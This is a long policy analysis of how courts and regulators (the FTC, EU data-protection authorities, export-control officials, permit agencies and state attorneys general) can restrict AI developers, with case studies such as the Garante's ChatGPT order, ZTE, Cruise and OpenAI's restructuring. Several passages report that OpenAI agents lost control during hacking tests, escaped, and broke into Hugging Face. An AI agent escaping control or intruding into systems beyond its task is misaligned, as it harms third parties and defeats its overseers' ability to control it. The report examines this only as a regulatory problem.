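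A temporary order is meant to protect the court's ability to give proper relief at the end of a case. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court refused to let a judge freeze property that no final judgment could have dealt with. State courts have their own rules, but the same reasoning would count against Florida. If the state could not win a ban on training after proving everything in its complaint, it has a weak claim to a temporary ban. Florida's motion comes closer than any other government action in 2026 to using a peripheral violation to control the core harm.

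Under the FTC Act, a judge deciding whether to halt a practice early considers how likely the FTC is to win and where the public interest lies. The statute does not mention irreparable harm, so the FTC might be able to stop a dangerous kind of test without proving that a catastrophe was likely. It would still need good evidence that the test broke consumer law.

A consumer-protection case has already led to a ban on using an AI system. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, leading staff to follow and confront innocent people. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for security or surveillance. The ban covered the practice that had injured people. By analogy, if OpenAI kept losing control of agents during hacking tests and nothing else had worked, a judge might reasonably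 forbid those tests. The judge could stop all training only after finding that training itself broke the law, or that no narrower order would prevent the violations.

A public-nuisance claim might allow a wider order, because it concerns danger to the community, not just the company's dealings with customers. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was poisonous, and made them help pay to remove it. Other states have been less willing to extend the idea. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465m nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of lawful products.

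In both cases people had already suffered the harm. Judges can also stop a nuisance before it begins, but they usually want strong evidence that it will occur. The agents' break-ins could meet that standard if they keep happening. A claim that a future model may destroy civilisation would face the same problem of proof that made consumer law attractive.

Officials may get more from a settlement than from a judgment, because a company can agree to measures that a court could not have imposed after a trial, provided they serve the purposes of the law it was accused of breaking. The Associated Press reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18bn and promised stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to teenagers. OpenAI, which faces separate suits in many states, might similarly accept outside inspections of its tests to end the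 litigation. Pressure to settle could also lead a company to accept a bad rule that it would have defeated in court.

A settlement with the FTC also makes the next violation much easier to punish. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid no penalty. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn to settle charges that it had violated that order.

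## Data-protection orders against AI developers

Privacy regulators in Europe can restrict an AI service without first getting a court's approval. Italy restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and the service was unavailable there for four weeks. Italy and South Korea later acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. US officials have made companies destroy models built on unlawfully collected data. These orders changed privacy notices, age checks and the data that companies could use, but there is no good evidence that any of them made a catastrophe less likely.

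### What a privacy regulator can order

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the "processing" of information about identifiable people, which means almost any use of it. A company needs a legal ground for processing, such as a person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. Developers usually rely on legitimate interest to train language models, because the text they copy from the web includes facts about millions of people who never consented to this use.

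Each EU country has a data-protection authority. An authority that finds a breach can limit or ban the processing, temporarily or permanently, and order the company to erase data. For the more serious breaches, it can also fine the company up to €20m or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20bn could face a fine of up to €800m, even if nobody suffered physical harm or lost money.

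The GDPR also requires companies to show that they comply. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, faulted OpenAI partly because it could not prove it had chosen a legal ground before it began training. According to the decision fining the company, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI wrote its first draft assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks on 24 February 2023, nearly three months after launch. The company carries the burden of proof, much as it would under a licensing law, but only on privacy, so the authority cannot make a developer prove that its model won't help someone build a biological weapon.

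### When unlawful training affects the model

A model trained on data its developer had no right to use may itself be unlawful. Ireland's data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, when this would be the case. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer depends largely on whether the model retains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data about people in its training set, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Authorities should check this rather than rely on the developer's word.

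The opinion considers three situations:

- The developer runs a model that retains personal data. The authority decides case by case how far the unlawful training affects the model's later use.
- Another company runs such a model. The authority should ask whether that company checked how the developer had obtained the data, especially if a regulator or court had already found a breach.
- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, although the authority can still act over the training.

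A data-protection authority can order an AI developer to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may consider factors such as the risk to the people whose data the developer used, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, the feasibility of the remedy, and whether retraining the model would solve the problem.

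Suppose two models are equally helpful to someone building a biological weapon, but only one can recite strangers' phone numbers. A data-protection authority has much more power over that model, but its developer could escape most of that power by removing the phone numbers. An order against the developer would reduce the risk of an attack only if the fix were slow or expensive, for example because the developer had to retrain the model from scratch.

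The EDPB's opinion leaves so much to be decided case by case that both developers and their critics can find support in it. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, makes this point in the title of *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), which also criticises the rushed timetable.

### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

Before it acted against ChatGPT, the Italian authority, the Garante, acted against Replika, a much smaller chatbot that offers an artificial friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. It did so because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people, according to the Italian news site La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana. In June the Garante suspended the order on conditions that included age checks. Luka added the checks, but the Garante found that they still did not work properly when it fined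 the company €5m in April 2025. The Garante's action made users safer from some harms, but nobody had thought that Replika might cause a catastrophe.

The case against ChatGPT began with a bug that showed some users the titles of other people's chats on 20 March 2023 and may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order limiting OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy. In the order, which went well beyond the bug, the Garante said that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, had no legal ground for training on it, produced false statements about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy and offering to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

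On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions. Among other things, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, and correct false statements about them or erase the data. It also had to ask users their age, plan proper age checks and run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

By then OpenAI had published a new privacy notice, created a form for objections, and given users a way to keep their chats out of training. New users had to enter a date of birth. Later that year OpenAI said an outside company, Yoti, would check ages from identity documents or selfies. OpenAI was still looking for a way to correct false statements, so people could only send in requests.

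These changes gave people more control over their data but did not make the underlying models less capable. OpenAI did not have to retrain a model or test one for dangerous abilities, and GPT-4, its most capable public model, remained available in other countries. Programmers in Italy lost a useful tool for four weeks, and economists later measured the effects.

### The fine that a Rome court annulled

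The Garante fined OpenAI €15m in November 2024 and announced the decision the next month. It divided the fine as follows:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proven legal ground for training, poor information for the public and no age checks | €9m |
| Failing to run the information campaign as ordered | €5.68m |
| Failing to report the March 2023 bug to the Garante | €0.32m |

The bug that started the case accounted for only 2% of the fine, partly because it had affected at most 440 users in Italy. South Korea's regulator had already fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about €2,500) for failing to report the same bug on time. More than a third of the Italian fine was for disobeying the Garante's instructions about publicity.

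The total fine came to 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half within 60 days, but it went to court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount.

A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU base normally leads on processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, but on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally charged the company, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base.

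The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. The court held that the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. The judge relied heavily on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which she treated as authoritative although it was not binding. If other judges do the same, Opinion 28/2024 could matter more in court than its status suggests.

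The judge never decided whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga made this point once the full reasons became available. Commentators have sometimes described the ruling too broadly. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the hearing, said the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision. The Forum also counted the OpenAI fine as Europe's only one of its kind, missing the fine against Replika's maker.

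OpenAI paid none of the fine, and the court also cancelled a new six-month information campaign. OpenAI had made the improvements to ChatGPT in response to the temporary restriction, so that it could return to the Italian market. Regulators may therefore do more to change an AI company's behaviour by restricting its service for a few weeks than by imposing a fine that takes years to defend.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

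Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days in January 2025. The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and how they used it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January restricted their use of Italians' data, with immediate effect.

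The Garante's stated grounds for restricting DeepSeek included storing data in China in breach of security rules and having no legal representative in the EU, according to Romano's commentary on the order. The restriction had no end date, and D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* calls it definitive, unlike the temporary one on ChatGPT. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had also published its model for anyone to download. People in Italy could still run the model on their own computers or use it through another company, since the order covered neither.

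South Korea's privacy regulator obtained more changes from DeepSeek with a milder restriction. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and suspended new downloads on 15 February, but existing users kept access. The regulator found that the company had sent personal data to firms in China and the United States without users' consent, and had also passed on what people typed to the chatbot. DeepSeek stopped passing on these prompts, let users keep them out of training, and introduced a Korean privacy policy and an age check. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

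Officials in several countries were more worried about espionage. South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, Taiwan and Australia banned it from government systems, and South Korea's intelligence agency accused the app of collecting too much data, including typing patterns that could identify people. The privacy violation was closely related to the security worry, because stopping data transfers to China would directly reduce the risk that the Chinese government could read what Koreans type, whatever the regulator's motive.

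The orders did not address the risk of catastrophe. In February 2025 Dario Amodei said that DeepSeek's model was worse at withholding rare information about biological weapons than any other model his company had tested, although he did not think it was dangerous yet. Amodei runs a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his judgement. But if he was right, the model gave out this information just as readily after DeepSeek fixed its privacy policy, and neither regulator could control the downloadable version.

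### Changing what companies train on

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It has influenced the training of AI models mainly by negotiating with these companies. In 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the Grok chatbot. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over about three months, and Grok stayed available. Meta postponed similar plans at the regulator's request, then began training on public posts almost a year later, after adding notices and ways to object.

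More recently, the Data Protection Commission intervened over AI agents that connect to people's email and direct messages. Several companies had planned to train models on what their agents found there. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, says that the companies have now promised not to, and that such training would break the GDPR. The Commission obtained these promises within weeks and without a formal order.

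The promises protect people who write to someone with an AI agent and don't know that it can read their messages. But they limit only what companies do with the messages afterwards, and agents can still connect to inboxes. That access matters more if the concern is that an agent will misuse it or escape control. The Commission also did not name the companies, so outsiders can't easily check whether they keep the promises.

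Belgium's Autorité de protection des données issued a formal order against a smaller company in November 2026. According to its *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the company's chatbot app had trained its models on sensitive information, such as users' health or religion, without their explicit consent. The company has four months to comply, after which it must pay up to €2,000 for each day of delay. The authority accepted training on users' ordinary conversations, so the company could comply by filtering out the sensitive ones and continue to improve its models.

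### Was privacy the real concern?

The regulators can answer the charge of pretext by saying that they enforced privacy law to protect privacy. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and in March 2023 ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and no reliable way to keep out young children. Decode39, an Italian news site, quotes the Garante telling OpenAI that its action "was in no way meant to hamper the development of AI". If the officials were not trying to prevent a catastrophe, they had no hidden aim and the case was ordinary enforcement.

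The timing made some people doubt this. The professional association ISACA notes that the order came two days after an open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems. Scudiero (2023) argued in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* that the Garante had in effect granted the moratorium that Elon Musk and others wanted. This claim concerns only the order's result, which was also very different from what the letter sought. The Garante only limited the use of data about people in Italy, whereas the letter called for developers to stop training more powerful systems.

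The Garante's documents mostly support its account. None of the nine conditions concerned how capable OpenAI's models were or whether they were safe to build. An official who wanted to stop the training would be unlikely to have let ChatGPT return in exchange for a better privacy notice, online forms and a question about age. The Garante had restricted Replika on similar grounds almost two months earlier. In 2021 it had restricted TikTok over age checks, and in 2022 it had fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI and ordered it to erase data. Given this record, it would probably have acted against ChatGPT even if nobody had worried about human extinction.

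In its 2024 decision, the Garante justified treating OpenAI's breaches as serious by saying that the technology was disruptive and spreading very fast, with effects that people could hardly control. In context, this referred to control over their personal data. The passage suggests a broader unease about the technology, but it would be weak evidence of misuse of powers, which in EU law requires proof that an authority acted mainly for a purpose other than its stated one.

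Irish officials also seem to have been concerned with privacy. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of AI supervision. It groups its observations on the technology under six standard data-protection topics: transparency, legal grounds, the right to object, the amount of data used, children and automated decisions.

DeepSeek is a less clear case because the data was in China, which was both a privacy problem and a security worry. An official could have cared about both without knowing which mattered more. Still, DeepSeek had told a European regulator that European law did not apply to it, and an American company giving the same answer would probably have received an order too. The Garante fined the American company Clearview €20m after it also denied that European law applied to it.

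The European cases are therefore a good guide to what pretextual enforcement could achieve, although they are a poor test of it. An official who secretly wanted to stop a dangerous model would have the same powers as the Garante. If the company were willing to change its privacy practices, those powers would probably delay the model by weeks or months in one country.

### Model deletion orders in the United States

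A model deletion order goes further, because the company has to destroy the model as well as the data. The theory is that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. If it deletes unlawfully collected photographs but keeps a facial-recognition model trained on them, it still has most of their value. The FTC first applied the idea in 2019 to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception. It has since used it in several other cases, including these three:

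| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, facial data taken without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its diet app collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' consent | The children's data and any models derived from it |
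| Rite Aid (2023) | Its facial recognition wrongly identified customers as shoplifters | Images collected by the system and any models derived from them |

The deletions were permanent, but they did not end the technology. Everalbum had already closed its photo app and become Paravision, which sold facial recognition to businesses. Paravision said its newest model used none of the app's data. WW could keep offering its app if it got parents' consent. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition three years before its settlement, so the five-year ban mainly kept it from resuming. None of the three companies had a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, so the orders could not have reduced that risk.

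All three companies agreed to their orders, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed them on an unwilling company. A developer that contested such an order could cite *AMG Capital Management*, in which the Supreme Court said that the FTC's power to seek injunctions allowed it to stop future violations but not to recover past gains. Destroying a valuable model looks like taking away a past gain. The FTC could reply that the company exploits people's data each time it uses the model, so deletion stops a continuing wrong.

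### Whether an order could reach a frontier model

An order to delete a model trained on unlawfully collected data could in principle apply to a large model, because the legal theory does not depend on the model's size. The FTC has also worded its orders to cover models built even partly from such data. The most likely route is children's data. Florida's claim that OpenAI collected this data without parents' consent relies on the same federal privacy rules that WW allegedly broke. If the state proved both that claim and that the data was used in training, the WW order would be an obvious precedent.

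A judge would probably hesitate to order OpenAI to destroy a model used by hundreds of millions of people over children's chats that made up a tiny part of its training data. A narrower remedy may also be available, because developers usually train a model in stages, first on a huge collection of text and then on smaller sets of examples and conversations, and save copies along the way. If the unlawful chats entered only at a late stage, OpenAI could return to an earlier copy and repeat the later training without them. If they were in the original collection, OpenAI might have to retrain the model from the beginning, at far greater cost.

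Even a complete deletion would reduce the danger only until the company trained a similar model on its remaining data. The delay might be valuable if officials used it to pass a safety law or the company used it to improve its safeguards. But a company rushing to replace its main product might cut its safety tests short. Deletion would achieve very little if the developer had already published the model for download, as DeepSeek did, because other people would have copies.

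Deletion could also destroy evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators needed to know why the models had behaved that way, and one of the best ways to find out is to rerun the same models under controlled conditions. An official mainly worried about catastrophe should therefore prefer an order that takes a dangerous model out of use but keeps a secure copy for investigators. A privacy regulator may find that hard to justify, since the copy would still contain the data the company had no right to keep.

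## Export controls, permits and corporate approvals

OpenAI kept ChatGPT running in Italy while it fought a €15m fine, which a court later annulled. But a company that lacks a permission it needs has to stop, or put off its plans, until it satisfies the official who grants that permission. Officials have withheld export licences, operating permits and approvals for corporate deals from technology companies, sometimes while worrying about a wider danger that would have been hard to prove.

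Suppose a developer earns $40m a day from a model. A regulator that wants to fine it $400m, or ten days' revenue, has to prove a breach and may then wait years for appeals to end. Suspending a permit the model depends on would cost the company the same amount in ten days, and the loss would keep growing. To get the permit back, the company usually has to show that it meets the conditions, so missing evidence counts against it.

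American developers need no licence to train or release a model, so an official worried about a model has to use a permission the developer needs for something else, such as exporting chips, generating electricity or changing its corporate structure. A company that loses such a permission will look for the easiest way to get it back, which may have nothing to do with safety.

### ZTE

In 2012 the US House intelligence committee warned that China could use equipment from ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese telecoms companies, to spy on American networks, but it published no proof that China had done so. Investigators could, however, prove that ZTE had sent American technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions.

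ZTE agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to conspiring to evade sanctions, obstructing justice and making a false statement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. It also admitted 380 violations of export rules. The combined penalty was $1.19bn, of which the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) suspended $300m for a seven-year probation. The department also suspended a denial order, which would cut ZTE off from American goods, software and technology if the company broke the probation terms.

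ZTE had told the U.S. Department of Commerce that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. In March 2018 it admitted that this was false. It had paid full bonuses to employees who had broken the law and had not sent them letters of reprimand (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018). The department activated the denial order on 15 April, 40 days after the admission. Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018) gives the order's planned end date as March 2025.

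The order covered even common electronic parts and commercial software. According to JD Supra, American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products. ZTE's smartphones used Qualcomm chips. The company had survived a penalty of more than a billion dollars, but it could not make phones without parts, and in early May it announced that its main operations had stopped.

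The breach that stopped ZTE's business was only remotely related to the fear of spying. Cancelling the bonuses would not have made ZTE's equipment any less useful to Chinese intelligence. The department still had reason to care about the lie, because it relied on ZTE's reports to check that the company was obeying the settlement. Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's trade blog, quotes the department's conclusion that repeated false statements indicated what kind of company it was dealing with.

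On 13 May, during trade negotiations between the two countries, President Trump wrote that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business quickly, saying that too many people in China had lost their jobs. In June ZTE agreed to replace its board and senior managers and to pay for a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. It also had to pay $1bn and put another $400m in escrow, which it could lose if it broke the rules during a new ten-year probation. Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, lifted the ban on 13 July with its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final bill.

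The ban lasted 89 days. ZTE lost about 7bn yuan (roughly $1bn) in 2018 and returned to profit the next year. The new settlement gave the company strong reasons to obey export law but did little to address fears of spying. Congress addressed those fears more directly in August 2018, when it barred federal agencies from buying certain ZTE and Huawei equipment.

### Huawei

In January 2019 US prosecutors announced charges that Huawei had deceived banks about its business in Iran and broken sanctions. Huawei pleaded not guilty. In May, before any trial, the Commerce Department cited those allegations when it put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List. Suppliers generally need a licence to send American technology to the foreign organisations on this list, and officials would normally refuse it.

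The department needed much less evidence for the listing than prosecutors would need for a conviction. Officials can list a foreign company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court.

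This standard would be useful to a regulator worried about AI, because it covers risk without requiring proof that harm is likely. But officials who can act on a risk to national security have little need for a lesser violation. The department could have tried to justify its decision on broader grounds, but the alleged sanctions breach gave it concrete facts to cite. The list also covers only foreign organisations, so it can't be used against a US developer.

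The listing hurt Huawei slowly, because the company had stockpiled parts and the department issued temporary licences to keep existing phones and networks working. In 2020 the department extended the restrictions to chips made abroad with American technology, which cut Huawei off from its main chip manufacturer in Taiwan. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, and the company's revenue fell 29%, from 891bn yuan in 2020 to 637bn in 2021.

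By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862bn yuan. It had released a phone with an advanced processor made in China and was selling its own AI chips. The restrictions set Huawei back several years, but they gave the company and the Chinese government a strong reason to develop chips that US officials could not withhold. The same could happen if the United States used export controls to hold back a foreign AI developer, and the replacement technology might be harder to monitor.

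Political bargaining affected this case too. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 at the request of the United States. Within days, Trump said he might intervene if it helped him get a trade deal with China. In September 2021, US prosecutors let her go home under an agreement in which she admitted misleading a bank, and China released two Canadians it had detained soon after her arrest.

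### What export law covers for AI

Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials have repeatedly changed the details. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in exchange for licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, licences for a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. Johnson has also reported that the department has moved to place new restrictions on sales of AI chips abroad.

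A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2025, just before developers had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule would have exempted weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, and export law generally does not cover published technology.

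Services are harder to control. US officials have generally not treated renting a chip over the internet as an export, so a Chinese developer could train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia, for example. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department control remote access. Sanctions law is stricter. A developer that sells model access to a customer in North Korea violates it even if no hardware crosses a border.

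On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control catalogue. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

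Under draft export controls, a Chinese developer would need permission to run a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad, but could let foreigners use the model through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared.

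The draft would do little to prevent the misuse of a dangerous Chinese model. A foreigner seeking its help with a biological weapon could type the same question whether the servers were in Shanghai or Singapore. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that officials mentioned misuse and abuse as concerns. But the distinction between deploying a model abroad and offering access to it makes more sense if the main aim is to stop rivals from copying Chinese technology. *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. The same catalogue gave China bargaining power in 2020, when Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok. China added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the catalogue so that ByteDance would need its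 permission to sell them.

US officials could use shipping records to prove that an AI developer exported chips to an unlicensed customer, or payment records to prove that it sold model access to someone under sanctions. A false statement in an export licence application might be even easier to prove. The government can generally impose civil penalties without showing that the company knew it was breaking the law. The maximum penalty for each export violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, so an unlicensed shipment of chips worth $100m could cost the developer $200m.

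These breaches are at best partly related to the risk of catastrophe. Records of a chip shipment help show who has computing power, but not how carefully they use it. One US rule is much more closely related. It requires a licence to export almost anything if the exporter knows the buyer will use it to develop or make biological weapons, and awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. A developer could break that rule by sending a model to a buyer it had strong reasons to suspect. The developer probably would not break the rule by selling millions of subscriptions to a chatbot that some unknown customer might misuse, which is the case the regulator is likely to worry about.

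Even a ban as severe as ZTE's would affect an American developer less than it affected ZTE. The developer could lose foreign data centres and customers, but it could probably still buy chips and train models in the United States.

### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

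Cruise met the department the next day and showed officials a video of the crash. The department later said the video had ended before the dragging, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole recording. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

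The department knew of one very bad crash and had good reason to think that Cruise had not been open about it. Officials who could not trust the company's account of a crash had no basis for trusting the rest of the information that justified its permits. They did not have to prove in court that Cruise's taxis were more dangerous than human drivers. Proving that would have taken a long argument over statistics, and Cruise said that its taxis crashed less often than people did.

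The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for General Motors, reported in January 2024 that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video to officials, but a poor internet connection had interfered. The employees did not then mention the dragging, although more than 100 people at the company knew about it. The lawyers blamed bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive. The department could suspend the permits without settling whether they had.

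Cruise stopped its driverless taxis nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Over the following year Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1m in total: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5m to the federal road-safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report about the crash. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, having spent more than $10bn on the company.

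California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless taxi permits 22 days after the crash. The suspension was not pretextual, because the state had created the permits to keep driverless cars safe and the department used them for that purpose. But it is a good model of what a regulator could do about a developer that hides a dangerous incident, if the developer needed a permit. California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of similarly withholding information about agents that escaped during tests. He had no permit to suspend, so he had to sue. He sued more than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI can keep operating until a judge orders otherwise.

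An AI regulator would have to be careful about revoking permits for bad accident reporting. Losing a permit would give a company a strong reason to report the next accident well, but it might also lead the company to hide small incidents that it thinks nobody else will discover.

### Air permits for xAI's turbines

The dispute over xAI's gas turbines is a real example of a violation only remotely related to the risks of AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough electricity quickly, so xAI ran gas turbines without air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted as many as 35 turbines from the air. County officials had accepted that temporary turbines did not need permits if they stayed less than a year.

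People living nearby, in mostly black neighbourhoods with a long history of industrial pollution, objected to the smog-forming gases and formaldehyde. In June 2025 the law centre threatened to sue xAI on behalf of the civil-rights group NAACP. On 2 July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. A week later xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model until then. xAI then used the same reasoning to run turbines for another data centre across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that being portable did not exempt turbines from its permit rules.

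The residents wanted cleaner air, so their campaign was not a pretext for stopping Grok. But suppose an official had pursued the turbines because she feared the model. The maximum federal penalty is about $124,000 a day for each violation, or $45m a year, which is small compared with the billions that xAI spent on chips. An order to switch off the turbines would have been more serious, but xAI also had grid power and large batteries, so the official would have gained a delay of perhaps a few months.

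Regulators can use professional licensing rules in the same way. Pennsylvania has taken action against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly posed as licensed psychiatrists and offered to assess users. *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026) notes that almost every state could bring such a case through its licensing authorities. Pennsylvania wants the company to stop presenting chatbots as medical professionals. Such an order could protect people with mental illness, but the company could obey it by changing how its characters describe themselves.

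### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity whose mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to remove its commercial business from the charity's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated, are both responsible for protecting charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, so in this case she was in effect acting for all of humanity, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states.

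Investors could not safely fund the new structure while two states might sue to block it. OpenAI first dropped the plan to end the charity's control. In October 2025, after more than a year of review and negotiation, Jennings and California's Rob Bonta agreed not to object to a revised plan. Under that plan, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would appoint the board of a new for-profit company. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, worth $130bn according to LAist.

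The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) commits OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. A safety committee of the foundation's board oversees how the company develops and releases models. The committee can require precautions or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a company director.

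OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission every year, send senior managers to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and give him 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or of mission. The company agreed to keep its headquarters in California, which protects jobs and tax revenue but does not guard against dangerous AI. Bonta mentioned this promise alongside safety in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

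Charity law gave the attorneys general this influence because OpenAI's founders had made benefiting humanity part of its purpose. An official enforcing that purpose has to consider whether the technology is safe, so these commitments relate much more closely to the core harm than anything ZTE promised. Neither attorney general had to prove that a model was dangerous, but the same method wouldn't work on a developer that had never been a charity.

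Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw some good in the committee's power to halt releases and the rule about directors, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

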